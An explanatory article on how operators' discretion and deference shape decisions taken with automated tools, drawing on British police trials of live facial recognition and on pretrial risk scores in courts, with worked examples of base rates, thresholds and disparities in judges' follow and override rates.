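# How operators' discretion and deference shape decisions made with automated systems

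## What operators do between a system's output and a decision

Police forces, courts, welfare offices and hospitals use many automated systems that produce an *output*, which may be a score, an alert or a recommendation, and leave a person to decide, or help decide, what to do about it. That person is the *operator*. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, distinguished these partly automatic decisions from fully automatic ones. A spam filter removes an e-mail without anyone looking, but a bank employee who reads a computer's credit assessment can still lend to a customer with a bad rating or refuse one with a good rating. The outcome therefore depends on the employee as well as the software, and an accuracy figure for the software doesn't cover the employee's part in the decision.

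### A watchlist alert and a risk score

In *live facial recognition*, a camera films people walking along a busy street. Software measures each face, compares it with a *watchlist* (a set of images of people whom the police want to find) and gives each comparison a similarity score. When a score passes a certain level, an alert showing both faces appears on the screen of a police officer in a van on the street. The officer judges whether the alert is credible enough to act on, a step that researchers call *adjudication*. If the officer decides it is, colleagues on the pavement try to stop the person and check who they are. They may then make an arrest, or they may have to let an innocent pedestrian go. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, states that an officer on the ground always decides what action, if any, to take.

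That decision can be hurried. Fussey, Davies and Innes (2020), in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, describe an alert in central London in December 2018. The officer in the van tried to radio for someone to intercept the suspect, but the radio and mobile tablets failed. He set off across Leicester Square on foot, after a decision that the observers called near instant. The alert was wrong. On a calmer look, the watchlist image showed moles and the street image did not, and the eyes were different colours. With a working radio and half a minute to compare the pictures, the same officer might have dismissed the alert and left the person alone.

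A court might use a pretrial risk tool to help a judge decide whether a man charged with burglary waits for trial at home or in jail. A clerk enters his age, his pending charges and his record of missed hearings. The tool scores him 8 out of 10 and recommends detaining anyone who scores above 6. One judge reads the score and detains him, and he loses his job within a fortnight. Another judge, given the same score, asks about the missed hearings, learns that he was in hospital on both dates, and releases him on condition that he reports to the police every week. He may or may not then turn up for trial.

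The judges could differ because they had *discretion*, which is room to choose between courses of action that the rules leave open, including doing nothing. *Deference* means giving a system's output more weight than one's own judgement or other evidence. The judge who detained the man may have deferred to the tool, or may have agreed with it and would have detained him anyway. The release order is an *override*, a decision that departs from what the system recommended. The *follow rate* is the share of a system's recommendations that operators act on. If an officer receives ten alerts and orders stops on six, the follow rate is 60%. The follow rate doesn't distinguish agreement from deference, or show whether those six alerts were the right ones to act on.

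### Thresholds and base rates

An output can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is an alert for someone who is not on the watchlist, or a high score for a defendant who would have returned to court. A *false negative* is a missing alert for someone who is on the watchlist, or a low score for a defendant who then fails to return. Raising the *threshold*, the score above which the system issues an alert, reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

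Suppose four people on the list get similarity scores of 0.66, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.53, and four strangers get 0.60, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.50. With the threshold at 0.55, the officer gets six alerts, three right and three wrong, and one listed person walks by unnoticed. At 0.59, the officer gets three alerts, two right and one wrong, and two listed people walk by. No threshold sorts all eight correctly. Fussey and colleagues report that South Wales Police raised its threshold over time from the supplier's recommended 0.55 to 0.59, while London's Metropolitan Police stayed at 0.55. After that change, a comparison that scored 0.57 would have produced an alert in London but not in Cardiff, because of a choice somebody in each force had made before any operator looked at a screen.

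How much an operator should trust an alert also depends on the *base rate*, the share of wanted people among everyone who passes. The Home Office factsheet reports National Physical Laboratory tests of the algorithm both forces have used. At police settings, the system has an 89% chance of picking out someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, the chance of a false alert is at most 1 in 6,000. The table applies these figures to two hypothetical days on which 60,000 people walk past the camera, treating the false-alert figure as a rate per passer-by.

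| | 20 wanted people pass | 2 wanted people pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | about 18 | about 2 |
| Wanted people missed | about 2 | fewer than 1 |
| False alerts | about 10 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 64% | 15% |

The software is equally accurate on both days, but an alert is probably right on the day when more wanted people pass by and probably wrong on the other. "One in 6,000" is the chance that an innocent passer-by triggers an alert, which is easy to confuse with the chance that an alert points to an innocent passer-by. The factsheet adds that the false alert rate in practice has been far lower than the worst case. The base rate still matters even if false alerts are ten times rarer, because the shares of alerts that are correct then become roughly 95% and 64%.

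The same arithmetic applies in court. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants would miss their hearing if released, and that the tool gives a high score to 70 of them and to 180 of the other 900. Of the 250 defendants with high scores, 180 would attend their hearing, so a judge who takes a high score to mean that a defendant will miss it will be wrong about most of them.

### Trusting too much and too little

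Psychologists call one kind of operator error *automation bias*. Skitka divided it into two types in *Automation*, a report on research with NASA. People make an *error of commission* when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when an officer orders a stop although the two faces plainly differ. They make an *error of omission* when they overlook a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, as when an officer stops watching the street because the screen shows no alerts, and misses a wanted man the officer would know by sight. The chase across Leicester Square looks like an error of commission, though the officer had so little time that haste alone could explain it.

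People may follow a computer's advice for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that computer recommendations can seem infallible, and that officials who follow them can hope to carry less of the blame. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including medical diagnostics, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for their decisions.

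The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, in which people discount a system's advice, typically after seeing it err, even where it outperforms them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late. The driver will shrug off the mistake, but many drivers would hesitate to use satellite navigation again if it made the same one. In one of the paper's experiments, participants forecast how well business students had done, then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Some had first watched the model make fifteen forecasts and had seen the true results. Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

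The study's design limits how far its results apply to courts, because participants received the same data the model used and had little to set against its output except their own reading of those data. The judge who learned about the hospital stay had information that the tool lacked. Overriding the tool for that reason is not a sign of aversion to it, and an assessor who counts every override as aversion will misread a conscientious judge.

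### Two lines of research

Sociologists and lawyers were studying officials' discretion long before police forces had face-matching software. In *Justice Without Trial*, Skolnick (1966) examined a city police department to learn how people who enforce the criminal law come to interpret the rules that constrain them. He concluded that officers on the street largely determined when, how and against whom the law was enforced. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis proposed eliminating unnecessary discretion and controlling the rest by confining it with rules, structuring it through openness, and checking it through supervision and review. He wanted the best degree of control for each power, which was not necessarily the greatest.

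Reiss (1970), a sociologist who reviewed the book for the *Michigan Law Review*, objected that Davis had not explained how to find the best degree and had offered no before-and-after evidence that more control produced more justice. Reiss also pointed out that rules can create discretion. This objection also applies to risk scores. If a court tells its judges to detain everyone who scores above 6 "save in exceptional circumstances", each judge must decide what is exceptional.

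*Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) examined how working conditions affect the choices of "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal with citizens face to face, have considerable independence and can greatly affect people's lives. The paper concentrates on police officers, teachers and lower court judges; Lipsky's later book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), also covers welfare departments and legal services offices. These workers often have too little time and information, face threats or challenges to their authority, and must meet conflicting expectations. They cope by simplifying and falling into routines. Lower court judges in big cities, who processed tens of thousands of cases a year, set bail without knowing the defendant's background. A score from 1 to 10 is a very convenient simplification for judges in that position, and Lipsky's account gives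 a reason to expect that those with full dockets will rely on it, whatever its makers intended.

Engineers and psychologists came to study operators through work on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into four categories. *Use* means voluntarily switching an automated function on or off. *Misuse* means relying on automation too much, and *disuse* means neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* means that designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks are not automated. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected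 automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often arise because nobody considered the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses. On the day when 15% of alerts are correct, the other 85% are false alarms, and an officer may well have stopped trusting the system by the time a correct alert appears.

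Mistakes are harder to identify in studies of judges than in Skitka's flight simulation. Participants in the simulation knew that their gauges were always accurate and the automated aid was not, so the researchers could tell exactly when following the aid was a mistake. A judge has no equally reliable check on a risk score, and if the man with the score of 8 goes to jail, nobody finds out whether he would have returned to court.

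### When to follow and when to depart

In the earlier example of a day with 28 alerts, 18 were right and 10 were wrong. An officer who acts on every alert would stop 18 wanted people and 10 innocent ones. A second officer, who is good at recognizing faces, dismisses 8 of the wrong alerts and, by mistake, 2 of the right ones, and so stops 16 wanted people and 2 innocent ones. A third officer also acts on 18 alerts but stops 8 wanted people and all 10 innocent ones. The second and third officers have the same follow rate, 64%, but the second used discretion to remove most of the system's errors, while the third removed none and added ten by failing to stop wanted people.

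Deference is therefore not wrong in itself, because an operator who follows a correct output gets a correct result. There is a serious case for deferring often. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. But an average over many forecasting tasks does not show that a particular tool is reliable in a particular court, especially where the operator has facts that the tool lacks.

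An automated aid can improve accuracy overall while making people more likely to miss the events it fails to flag. Skitka's participants responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events with an aid and to about 84 without one. But of the six events that the aid failed to flag, participants with the aid missed 2.4 on average, compared with 0.2 for those without it.

The officer who acts on everything the system flags stops two more wanted people than the sharp-eyed colleague, but also eight more innocent people. Whether that is worth it depends on what the wanted people have done and how much a stop harms the person stopped. The similarity scores measure neither, so even a full count of errors can't settle which officer's approach is better.

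The order of questions matters when assessing such an arrangement. How often operators follow the system's output means little until the assessor knows whose decisions to count, and a sensible review procedure depends on whether overrides help or harm.

1. Is the assessment about the tool alone, or about the tool together with the people and institutions that use it? Andrew Selbst and colleagues call it the framing trap to evaluate the tool and leave the rest out.
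2. Where, from the choice of input to the final decision, does somebody exercise discretion?
3. How far do operators follow the output, and what would they have decided without it?
4. When operators override the system, are their decisions better or worse than its recommendations?
5. What time, information and authority do operators need in order to catch errors?
6. Which rules would make their review count for something?
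7. What do operators do once the system is in everyday use?

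## Decide what is being judged, the tool or the tool with its users

A supplier might promise a court that its risk tool recommends detention for equal shares of Black and white defendants. The court could test the tool on old case files, find that it does, and still detain the two groups at very different rates, because judges decide whether to follow the recommendations. Assessors therefore have to decide at the start whether to assess the recommendations or the detentions.

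Technical research has mostly studied the tools' recommendations. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces this to a habit computer scientists learn in their first course, of describing a system as a black box with inputs and outputs and leaving out its surroundings. The habit is useful because it lets programmers reuse a method for predicting loan defaults to predict missed court hearings. But almost all the papers that proposed definitions of a fair algorithm included only the model and its data in the box, and left out the people who would use the model.

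Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as criminal justice, and that calling a tool fair apart from its setting is a category error. They don't need a claim that strong. If a tool gives higher scores to one of two groups that are equally likely to attend court, the tool has a defect, whoever uses it. But it's hard to dispute their narrower point that a court can't infer from a test of the tool alone how it will treat defendants.

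### Three frames for one risk tool

They distinguish three ways to draw the boundary around what is being judged, which the burglary defendant with a score of 8 can illustrate. In the *algorithmic frame*, designers have already chosen how to represent defendants (age, pending charges, missed hearings) and which outcome to predict. Evaluators then ask how well the scores match that outcome, both in the training data and in new cases. For example, they would check how often people who score 8 miss a hearing.

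In the *data frame*, evaluators can question those earlier choices. They can ask whether a record of missed hearings counts a hospital stay the same way as an escape, or whether the tool scores Black and white defendants differently. They can remove bias from the training data or require the model to meet a mathematical measure of fairness. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame.

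In the *sociotechnical frame*, evaluators also consider the decisions of people and institutions. They ask what judges do when they see a score of 8, and whether judges respond to it the same way for everyone.

The *framing trap* is to promise something about the whole system, such as fair treatment, after modelling only part of it. A pretrial tool predicts missed hearings, but people judge the court's fairness by whether it releases defendants on a promise to return, sets bail or orders detention. Selbst and colleagues consider a tool guaranteed to keep racial disparity in treatment below some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk. They argue that a judge who adopts only some of the recommendations may in effect shift the threshold, which makes the guarantee much weaker. If the judge is also biased about which recommendations to change, the guarantee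 may be worthless.

### From recommendations to detentions

Selbst and colleagues make this argument in words, but a little arithmetic makes it easier to test. Take one group of defendants and let *r* be the share for whom the tool recommends detention. Judges follow a share *f* of those recommendations, which adds *f·r* to the group's detention rate. The tool recommends release for everyone else, a share of 1 − *r*. Judges override a share *o* of those recommendations and detain the person anyway, which adds *o*·(1 − *r*). So:

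detention rate = *f·r* + *o*·(1 − *r*)

The same expression can be written as *o* + (*f* − *o*)·*r*. If judges always follow the tool, *f* is 1, *o* is 0 and the detention rate equals *r*, so a guarantee about recommendations is also a guarantee about detentions. The three cases below use invented numbers to show what happens when judges don't always follow the tool.

### Judges who respond differently to two groups

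Suppose the tool recommends detaining 20% of the people in each of two groups. Judges follow 90% of those recommendations for group A and 70% for group B. They also detain 5% of the people in group A whom the tool would release, and 2% of those in group B.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 200 | 200 |
| Judges detain, of those | 180 | 140 |
| Tool recommends release | 800 | 800 |
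| Judges detain, of those | 40 | 16 |
| Total in detention | 220 (22%) | 156 (15.6%) |

The court's decisions have a disparity of 6.4 percentage points, although the tool's recommendations have none. Four of those points come from detention recommendations that judges followed less often for group B, and the other 2.4 come from people the tool would have released. This supports the claim that a guarantee can lose all its validity when judges depart from the tool unevenly. An assessor who looked only at overall agreement could easily miss the problem, because judges follow the tool's recommendations for 94% of group A and 92.4% of group B.

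Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky, where a 2011 law directed judges to give more weight to risk scores. According to a study by Alex Albright, summarized in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), among defendants with low and moderate scores, white defendants then gained more leniency than Black defendants.

Unequal values of *f* don't prove prejudice. Suppose judges follow 90% of detention recommendations in felony cases and 60% in minor cases, regardless of the defendant's group. If felonies make up 80% of the recommendations for one group and 20% for the other, *f* is 84% for the first group and 66% for the second. The assessor would have to compare people with similar charges before accusing anyone of bias, and then ask whether the charges themselves were fair.

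Judges' departures from a tool's recommendations can also cancel a disparity. If the tool recommends detention for 30% of one group and 20% of the other, and judges follow 60% and 90% of those recommendations while detaining 2% of everyone else, the detention rates are 19.4% and 19.6%. Nearly equal rates don't mean that judges released the right people. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves more generally that algorithms that are fair in isolation can form an unfair system when combined, and that a combination can sometimes be fair even if its components seem unfair.

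### Judges who respond to both groups alike

If *f* and *o* are the same for both groups, subtracting one detention rate from the other gives:

gap in detentions = (*f* − *o*) × gap in recommendations

Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the gap shrinks unless judges follow the tool completely. In the unusual case where judges detain a larger share of the people the tool would release than of those it would detain, the gap reverses. With *f* at 80% and *o* at 5%, the multiplier is 0.75, and recommendation rates of 30% and 20% become detention rates of 27.5% and 20%. If judges ignore the tool and would not have agreed with it anyway, *f* equals *o* and the tool's disparity disappears from their decisions. This extreme is plausible, since Liu and colleagues mention a large employment-service pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

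When judges follow a tool only some of the time, but equally often for each group, the disparity in detentions is smaller than the disparity in recommendations. Partial adoption therefore does not always undermine the guarantee. It does when judges follow the tool more often for some groups or, as the next case illustrates, for some scores.

Even when judges using a tool produce a smaller disparity than the tool alone would, that disparity can be larger than the one that existed before the tool was introduced. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) give each judge a default decision, the one the judge would make without the tool. When a recommendation contradicts the default, the judge switches with a probability that Raji and Liu call responsiveness. Suppose that, in both groups, judges without the tool would detain 60% of the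 people it recommends detaining and 10% of the rest, and that they switch in half of all disagreements. They will then detain 80% of the first set of people (60% plus half of the remaining 40%) and 5% of the second, which are the values of *f* and *o* used above.

Without the tool, these judges would have detained 25% of one group and 20% of the other. The tool widened the gap from 5 points to 7.5, even though the judges softened its recommendations. Nobody could work out this effect from *f* and *o* alone, because it depends on the default decisions.

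### A judge who acts only on "high"

A tool sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk. Its designers set the thresholds so that 30% of each of two groups, A and B, are rated medium or high, and they assume that the court will treat those two categories alike. But the judge, perhaps because the jail is full, detains only defendants rated high, who make up 15% of group A and 5% of group B. The detention rates therefore differ by 10 percentage points, although the designers intended them to be equal.

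This is the shifted threshold that Selbst and colleagues warn about, and it supports their claim that such a shift can break a guarantee. The judge applied one rule to everybody and may not know who belongs to which group, yet followed half of the designers' "medium or high" recommendations for group A and a sixth of those for group B.

Designers can guard against this failure. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, point out that *demographic parity*, meaning equal shares of each group above a threshold, may hold at one threshold and fail at others. They propose *strong demographic parity*, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group, so that equal shares fall above any threshold a judge might choose. But if the groups actually miss court at different rates, identical distributions can't be right on average for both.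 Strong demographic parity also doesn't address the first case, in which judges responded differently to the same recommendation.

Thresholds often move because resources run short. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, modelled agencies that hand out help category by category, starting with the highest priority, until the budget is gone. Everyone within a category has the same chance of getting help, but the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as the budget shrinks. An agency that tested its tool in a year when it could help both the "high" and "medium" categories would learn little about the tool's fairness in a year when it could help only the "high" category.

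### How a score changes the judge

So far *f* and *o* have been fixed numbers, which assumes that the tool gives judges recommendations without changing their habits. Selbst and colleagues use the term *ripple effect trap* for overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Before a court adopts a risk tool, a probation officer may recommend release after talking to the defendant, and the judge forms a view of how likely the person is to return. Once the court uses risk scores, one judge might defer to them because they look more rigorous than anyone's impression, while another might resent a private company's influence over the court. Either judge may come to see their own role and expertise differently, and the probation officer may gain or lose influence. Judges may also use scores differently after seeing hundreds of them than they did in the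 first weeks.

Tools can also shift what a court tries to achieve. At sentencing, a risk score measures how dangerous someone might be, which is relevant to whether to lock the person up to prevent further crimes. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and retribution. A judge who has a number for one purpose and none for the others may give that one more weight without deciding to. The goal could also change after an election, if a new government took a tool meant to reduce the jail population and used it to keep more people in jail.

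Most of this is a list of possibilities. The paper supports it partly with studies of other technologies, such as Steve Barley's observation of two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians there were already in a power struggle, and they began to fight over who would manage the scanner and who would interpret its images as well. Because hospitals differ from courts, an assessor can't tell from such examples whether judges will defer more or less.

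Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) later tested one ripple effect more directly in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*. They asked participants to estimate how test-takers had done in mathematics. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. Some received one average for men and women together, and others received separate averages. Women had done better than men, but participants with the joint average rated women lower than men overall. Among participants with separate averages, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero.

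Leaving gender out of a prediction is a standard remedy in the data frame because it stops the tool itself from treating men and women differently. In this experiment, it also left people's mistaken beliefs uncorrected. Gillis and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and a mathematics test differs greatly from a bail hearing. A court may also have legal reasons to keep gender out of its tool. But the experiment is still a reason to measure *f* and *o* again whenever a supplier changes what the tool displays.

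Raji and Liu suggest that judges' responsiveness may rise as they see scores in a larger share of their cases, fall as the tool labels more people high risk, and fall as they see it make mistakes. The second possibility would complicate the formula by making *f* depend on *r*. Suppose a court lowers the threshold so that the tool recommends detention for 40% of defendants instead of 20%. If *f* stays at 80% and *o* at 5%, the detention rate rises from 20% to 35%. If the additional warnings bring *f* down to 60%, the detention rate rises only to 27%.

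### Other courts, other tests of fairness, and no tool at all

The remaining three traps matter here because each concerns something that users do or need. The *portability trap* is assuming that a tool will work in a new setting as it did in the old one. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. Similarly, values of *f* and *o* from one court may not hold in the next county, for instance if judges there must justify every override in writing.

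The *formalism trap* is to treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. Two courts might both detain 22% of a group, but only one might let a defence lawyer see the score and challenge a wrongly recorded absence. The formula gives them the same result, although the difference matters a good deal in law. What users do next also affects which errors matter most. If software passes a weak job applicant, the employer can still catch the mistake at the interview, but nobody may look again at a strong applicant it rejects. Selbst and colleagues suggest that false positives may be the greater concern in pretrial detention because they keep people locked up.

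People fall into the *solutionism trap* when they don't consider that the best solution may involve no new technology. Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in roughly the reverse of the order presented, so that this check comes before any work on a model. A court that wants fewer people in jail could compare a risk tool with its judges' present practice and with a rule that presumes release for everyone charged with a non-violent crime. If the rule works well enough, the court doesn't need to find out how judges would respond to a score.

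### How much of the court to include

One objection is that modelling people and institutions has no clear stopping point. A judge's decision may depend on the prosecutor, the space left in the jail, the next election and recent news coverage. Nobody would finish an assessment that had to cover all of that, and a supplier could reasonably reply that it can vouch only for its software.

Selbst and colleagues concede that nobody can design for every social contingency. Their answer draws on the sociologist John Law, who used the term *heterogeneous engineering* for planning at once what a system's technical parts and the people around them will do. A mobile phone needs batteries and wireless protocols, but also network companies, regulators and standards bodies. A company can't foresee every hurricane that may cut off the power, but it would be foolish to design a phone without learning about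 the networks that have to carry its calls.

They recommend that an assessment include at least one technical element and at least one social element, such as an institution, a legal requirement or a human decision. The assessor should then state which parts the assessment covers, so that others know how far any guarantee extends.

Under this advice, the supplier in the first case would make a conditional promise. The tool recommends detention for 20% of each group. If, in each group, judges follow at least 90% of those recommendations and detain at most 5% of the people whom the tool would release, each group's detention rate will be between 18% and 24%, so the gap can't exceed 6 points. The court can check both conditions from its own records. It would have found that judges followed only 70% of the detention recommendations for group B, which breaks the first condition. The actual gap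 was 6.4 points.

The weakness of this reply is that the one social element included may be the wrong one. Suppose judges set bail for 20% of people in each of two groups, but 30% of those people in the first group can't pay it, compared with 60% in the second. Then 6% of the first group and 12% of the second stay in jail for lack of money. An assessment that stopped at the judge's decision would show no difference between the groups. The paper's minimum of one social element is therefore too low for many purposes, and the boundary of the assessment should extend at least as far as the harm the court wants to avoid.

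Selbst and colleagues advise strong resistance to introducing a tool where the setting is too complex to model. This puts the burden of proof on the tool's supporters. They could argue that ordinary bail hearings are just as hard to model and may be worse, but that is a fair answer only if somebody has compared the two. The paper recommends that researchers make such comparisons between proposed tools and existing human processes, and run pilot studies before full use.

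### Evaluations that include the user

Researchers have since turned the general advice into study designs. Liu and colleagues treat the introduction of a prediction tool as a change of policy, and set out methods for studying the links between the score, the decision and the outcome. Even a perfectly accurate score changes nothing if officials ignore it, and a weak one might still help by making decisions more consistent. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish how well a tool used in courts predicts, how it compares with unaided judges, and how it affects judges who use it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and the effects on judges' decisions have so far been modest at most.

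The most direct way to study the effect on judges is to give them the recommendation in some cases and withhold it in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reported such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a pretrial risk assessment only in even-numbered cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used data from this trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool and the tool alone. The trial best supports the comparison between the judge alone and the judge with the tool, because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation. No defendant faced the tool without a judge, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results for the tool alone.

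Raji and Liu doubt that a trial of this kind can predict what happens when a court uses the tool in every case. A judge who sees scores in only half the cases may disregard them to treat everyone consistently. Suppose judges follow 60% of the scores when they see them in half their cases and 80% when they see them in every case, and that following every score would raise the share of defendants who must pay bail by 10 points. The trial would show an increase of 6 points, but using the tool in every case would produce an increase of 8. If frequent high scores tire judges instead, the trial would overestimate the effect. Raji and Liu suggest avoiding these errors by assigning judges, as well as cases, to different levels of exposure to the scores.

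Imai and colleagues tested whether recommendations in earlier cases affected later ones and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of cases but left the overall share of cases with scores unchanged, so it couldn't detect the problem they describe. They are right about the limits of the test, but their evidence comes from simulations that assume judges behave this way, so it remains open whether real judges do.

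*Applied and Filtered* (2026) extends the approach from the courts to hiring. It audits a public employment agency by following operational data through the whole recruitment process, and measures what an evaluation of the model alone would miss. Such audits need more than a copy of the software. *Access Denied* (2025), on auditors' access to data, calls for deeper access so that auditors can examine how predictions influence final decisions. In a court, they would need a record of each case that shows the defendant's group, the score, the recommendation, whether the judge saw it and what the judge decided. An assessor who has only the scores and thresholds can calculate *r* but not *f* or *o*.

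## Find where discretion enters, with two police trials as the example

Before live facial recognition software alerts an officer, several people have already chosen the street, compiled the watchlist, and set the score that triggers an alert. An assessor who starts with the alert misses those decisions. Two British police forces let researchers observe them during trials of the technology, along with the decisions officers made after each alert. The published observations are detailed enough to follow a single alert from planning to what officers did on the street.

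### Two trials and their observers

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at 12 events between mid-2017 and March 2018, including the Champions League football final in Cardiff and an Elvis festival in Porthcawl. London's Metropolitan Police ran 10 deployments between August 2016 and February 2019. Both forces used software from the Japanese company NEC. The Home Office paid for most of the Welsh trial on condition that the force commission an independent evaluation. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) reported the results in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police’s Use of Automated Facial Recognition*. The Metropolitan Police paid for its own trial. A public research council funded *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), which examined the last six deployments. Fussey and Murray sent the force a draft, but the force chose not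 to reply.

In Wales, observers spent 35 hours at seven deployments, moving between camera locations. They also analysed the system's alert records and the logbooks in which officers noted their decisions. In London, Fussey spent more than 50 hours watching six deployments from beginning to end, mostly beside the officers who judged the alerts. The London team also attended briefings, recorded the outcome of each alert on the spot, and checked its figures with the police evaluators.

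The two teams compared results only after each had collected most of its data, and Fussey and colleagues then combined them. Similar findings from separate teams are stronger evidence than either set alone, although both teams observed the same supplier's product. Fussey and colleagues sort the influences on an alert into three groups. *Organizational factors* are a force's policies, routines and strategic choices, such as where to send the van. *System factors* are the hardware, software, settings and watchlist. *Operator factors* are how officers judge alerts and interact with the computer and each other. The groups overlap, since a watchlist is both a computer file and a policy about whom to look for.

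### One alert in ten hours

At the second Stratford deployment, on 26 July 2018, the system produced one alert in ten hours. It matched a woman near the Westfield shopping centre in east London with a watchlist entry that listed serious firearms offences. Officers in the control room judged the match credible and asked the team outside to stop her. The team lost her in the crowd, but the shopping centre's security cameras picked her up again. An identity check then showed that she was not the person on the watchlist.

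Planners had justified the site with crime figures for the whole borough, which had London's fourth highest rate of violence and fifth highest rate of robbery. But they put the cameras almost half a mile from the worst spot, partly because the equipment was easier to install at Westfield. If fewer wanted people pass a convenient site than a dangerous one, the base rate falls and each alert is more likely to be wrong. Some officers blamed the lack of alerts on the force's publicity for the deployment, and one said that everyone in the neighbourhood knew about it by the afternoon.

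The timing of a deployment can also undercut its purpose. In Soho, briefings described violence that peaked at weekends between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. But the cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday, from about 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., because they worked poorly in the dark and the force was short of officers at night. Small accidents can also affect how well the cameras work. In Cardiff, a flag seller set up his stall in front of a camera, and a large Italian flag kept blocking the view. The officers discussed moving him on, then noticed that people looked up as they approached the stall, which gave the camera a better view of their faces.

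### Whom to look for

The watchlists at the six London deployments the observers saw ranged from 306 people, at Stratford, to 2,401. When the researchers asked what put someone on the Stratford lists, officers almost always mentioned violence, but they added other offences of "local interest" that they didn't define. From December 2018 the force narrowed the criterion to people wanted for violent offences, but "wanted" could mean either that a court had issued a warrant or that the police wanted to question them. Some officers told Fussey and Murray that unfiltered crime reports went into the lists, but others in the force disputed this.

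Compiling a list was slow because officers retyped details from one database into another and cropped screenshots of custody photographs by hand. They finished the Soho list nearly two weeks before the deployment, so it was out of date by then. The system correctly matched one man there to an entry for someone wanted for serious violence, but he told the officers that the courts had already dealt with that case. A more current database showed that he was now wanted for malicious communications, a lesser offence that would probably not have put him on the list, and they arrested him for that. In Romford, nobody had removed a 15-year-old boy from the list although his case was closed, so officers questioned him when the system correctly matched him.

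Fussey and colleagues interpret the watchlist using the sociologist David Matza's 1969 distinction between incidental and bureaucratic suspicion. *Incidental suspicion* starts with a crime and works towards a person, as when a detective finds a fingerprint on a broken window and looks for its owner. *Bureaucratic suspicion* starts with people already in the files, as when the detective calls on every known burglar in the district. A watchlist of custody photographs automates bureaucratic suspicion. Officers recognize a suspect because a computer has suggested the name, and then act on a suspicion that did not begin with their own observation.

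The description fits some entries better than others. If a court has issued a warrant for someone who skipped bail, the suspicion is specific, even if a machine finds the person. South Wales Police listed people suspected of picking pockets at concerts in case they came to another one, which is much more bureaucratic. Matza's concern applies most strongly to this kind of entry, because having a record marks people as suspect regardless of what they are doing that evening. Past policing also determines who has a record, and police have focused disproportionately on young people and ethnic minorities.

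Police still had discretion over whom to put on watchlists after the trials. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had too much of this discretion. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* reports that in December 2023, senior officers told a House of Lords committee that they select watchlist images by the crime category attached to the photograph and do not assess the threat each person poses.

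### Pictures and thresholds

The quality of one person's photograph can affect how many strangers the police stop. For the Champions League final, South Wales Police collected watchlist pictures from several European forces, including surveillance and social media images of people smiling, squinting or tilting their heads. Davies and colleagues found that 15 people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of alerts, and 13 of them had pictures taken outside a custody suite. The force then switched to good custody images and changed how officers took them. But at a boxing match that October, an old photograph of one woman still produced false matches with nine people.

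Officers also had to choose how many faces the software would examine. The first settings in Cardiff allowed up to 300 faces a second, but the computers froze in dense crowds. By late November 2017 the force had cut the figure to 50. A face that the software skips can't produce an alert, so a wanted person may get past without the reason being logged.

The South Wales threshold rose unevenly from 0.55 to 0.59. After many false alerts at 0.55, the force tried 0.60 at the Elvis festival and got very few alerts. It then lowered the threshold to 0.57 for the boxing match and raised it to 0.59 for the Six Nations rugby, where one van seems to have been left on the old setting. Each increase also moved decisions from officers to the software, which discards borderline faces without showing them to anyone.

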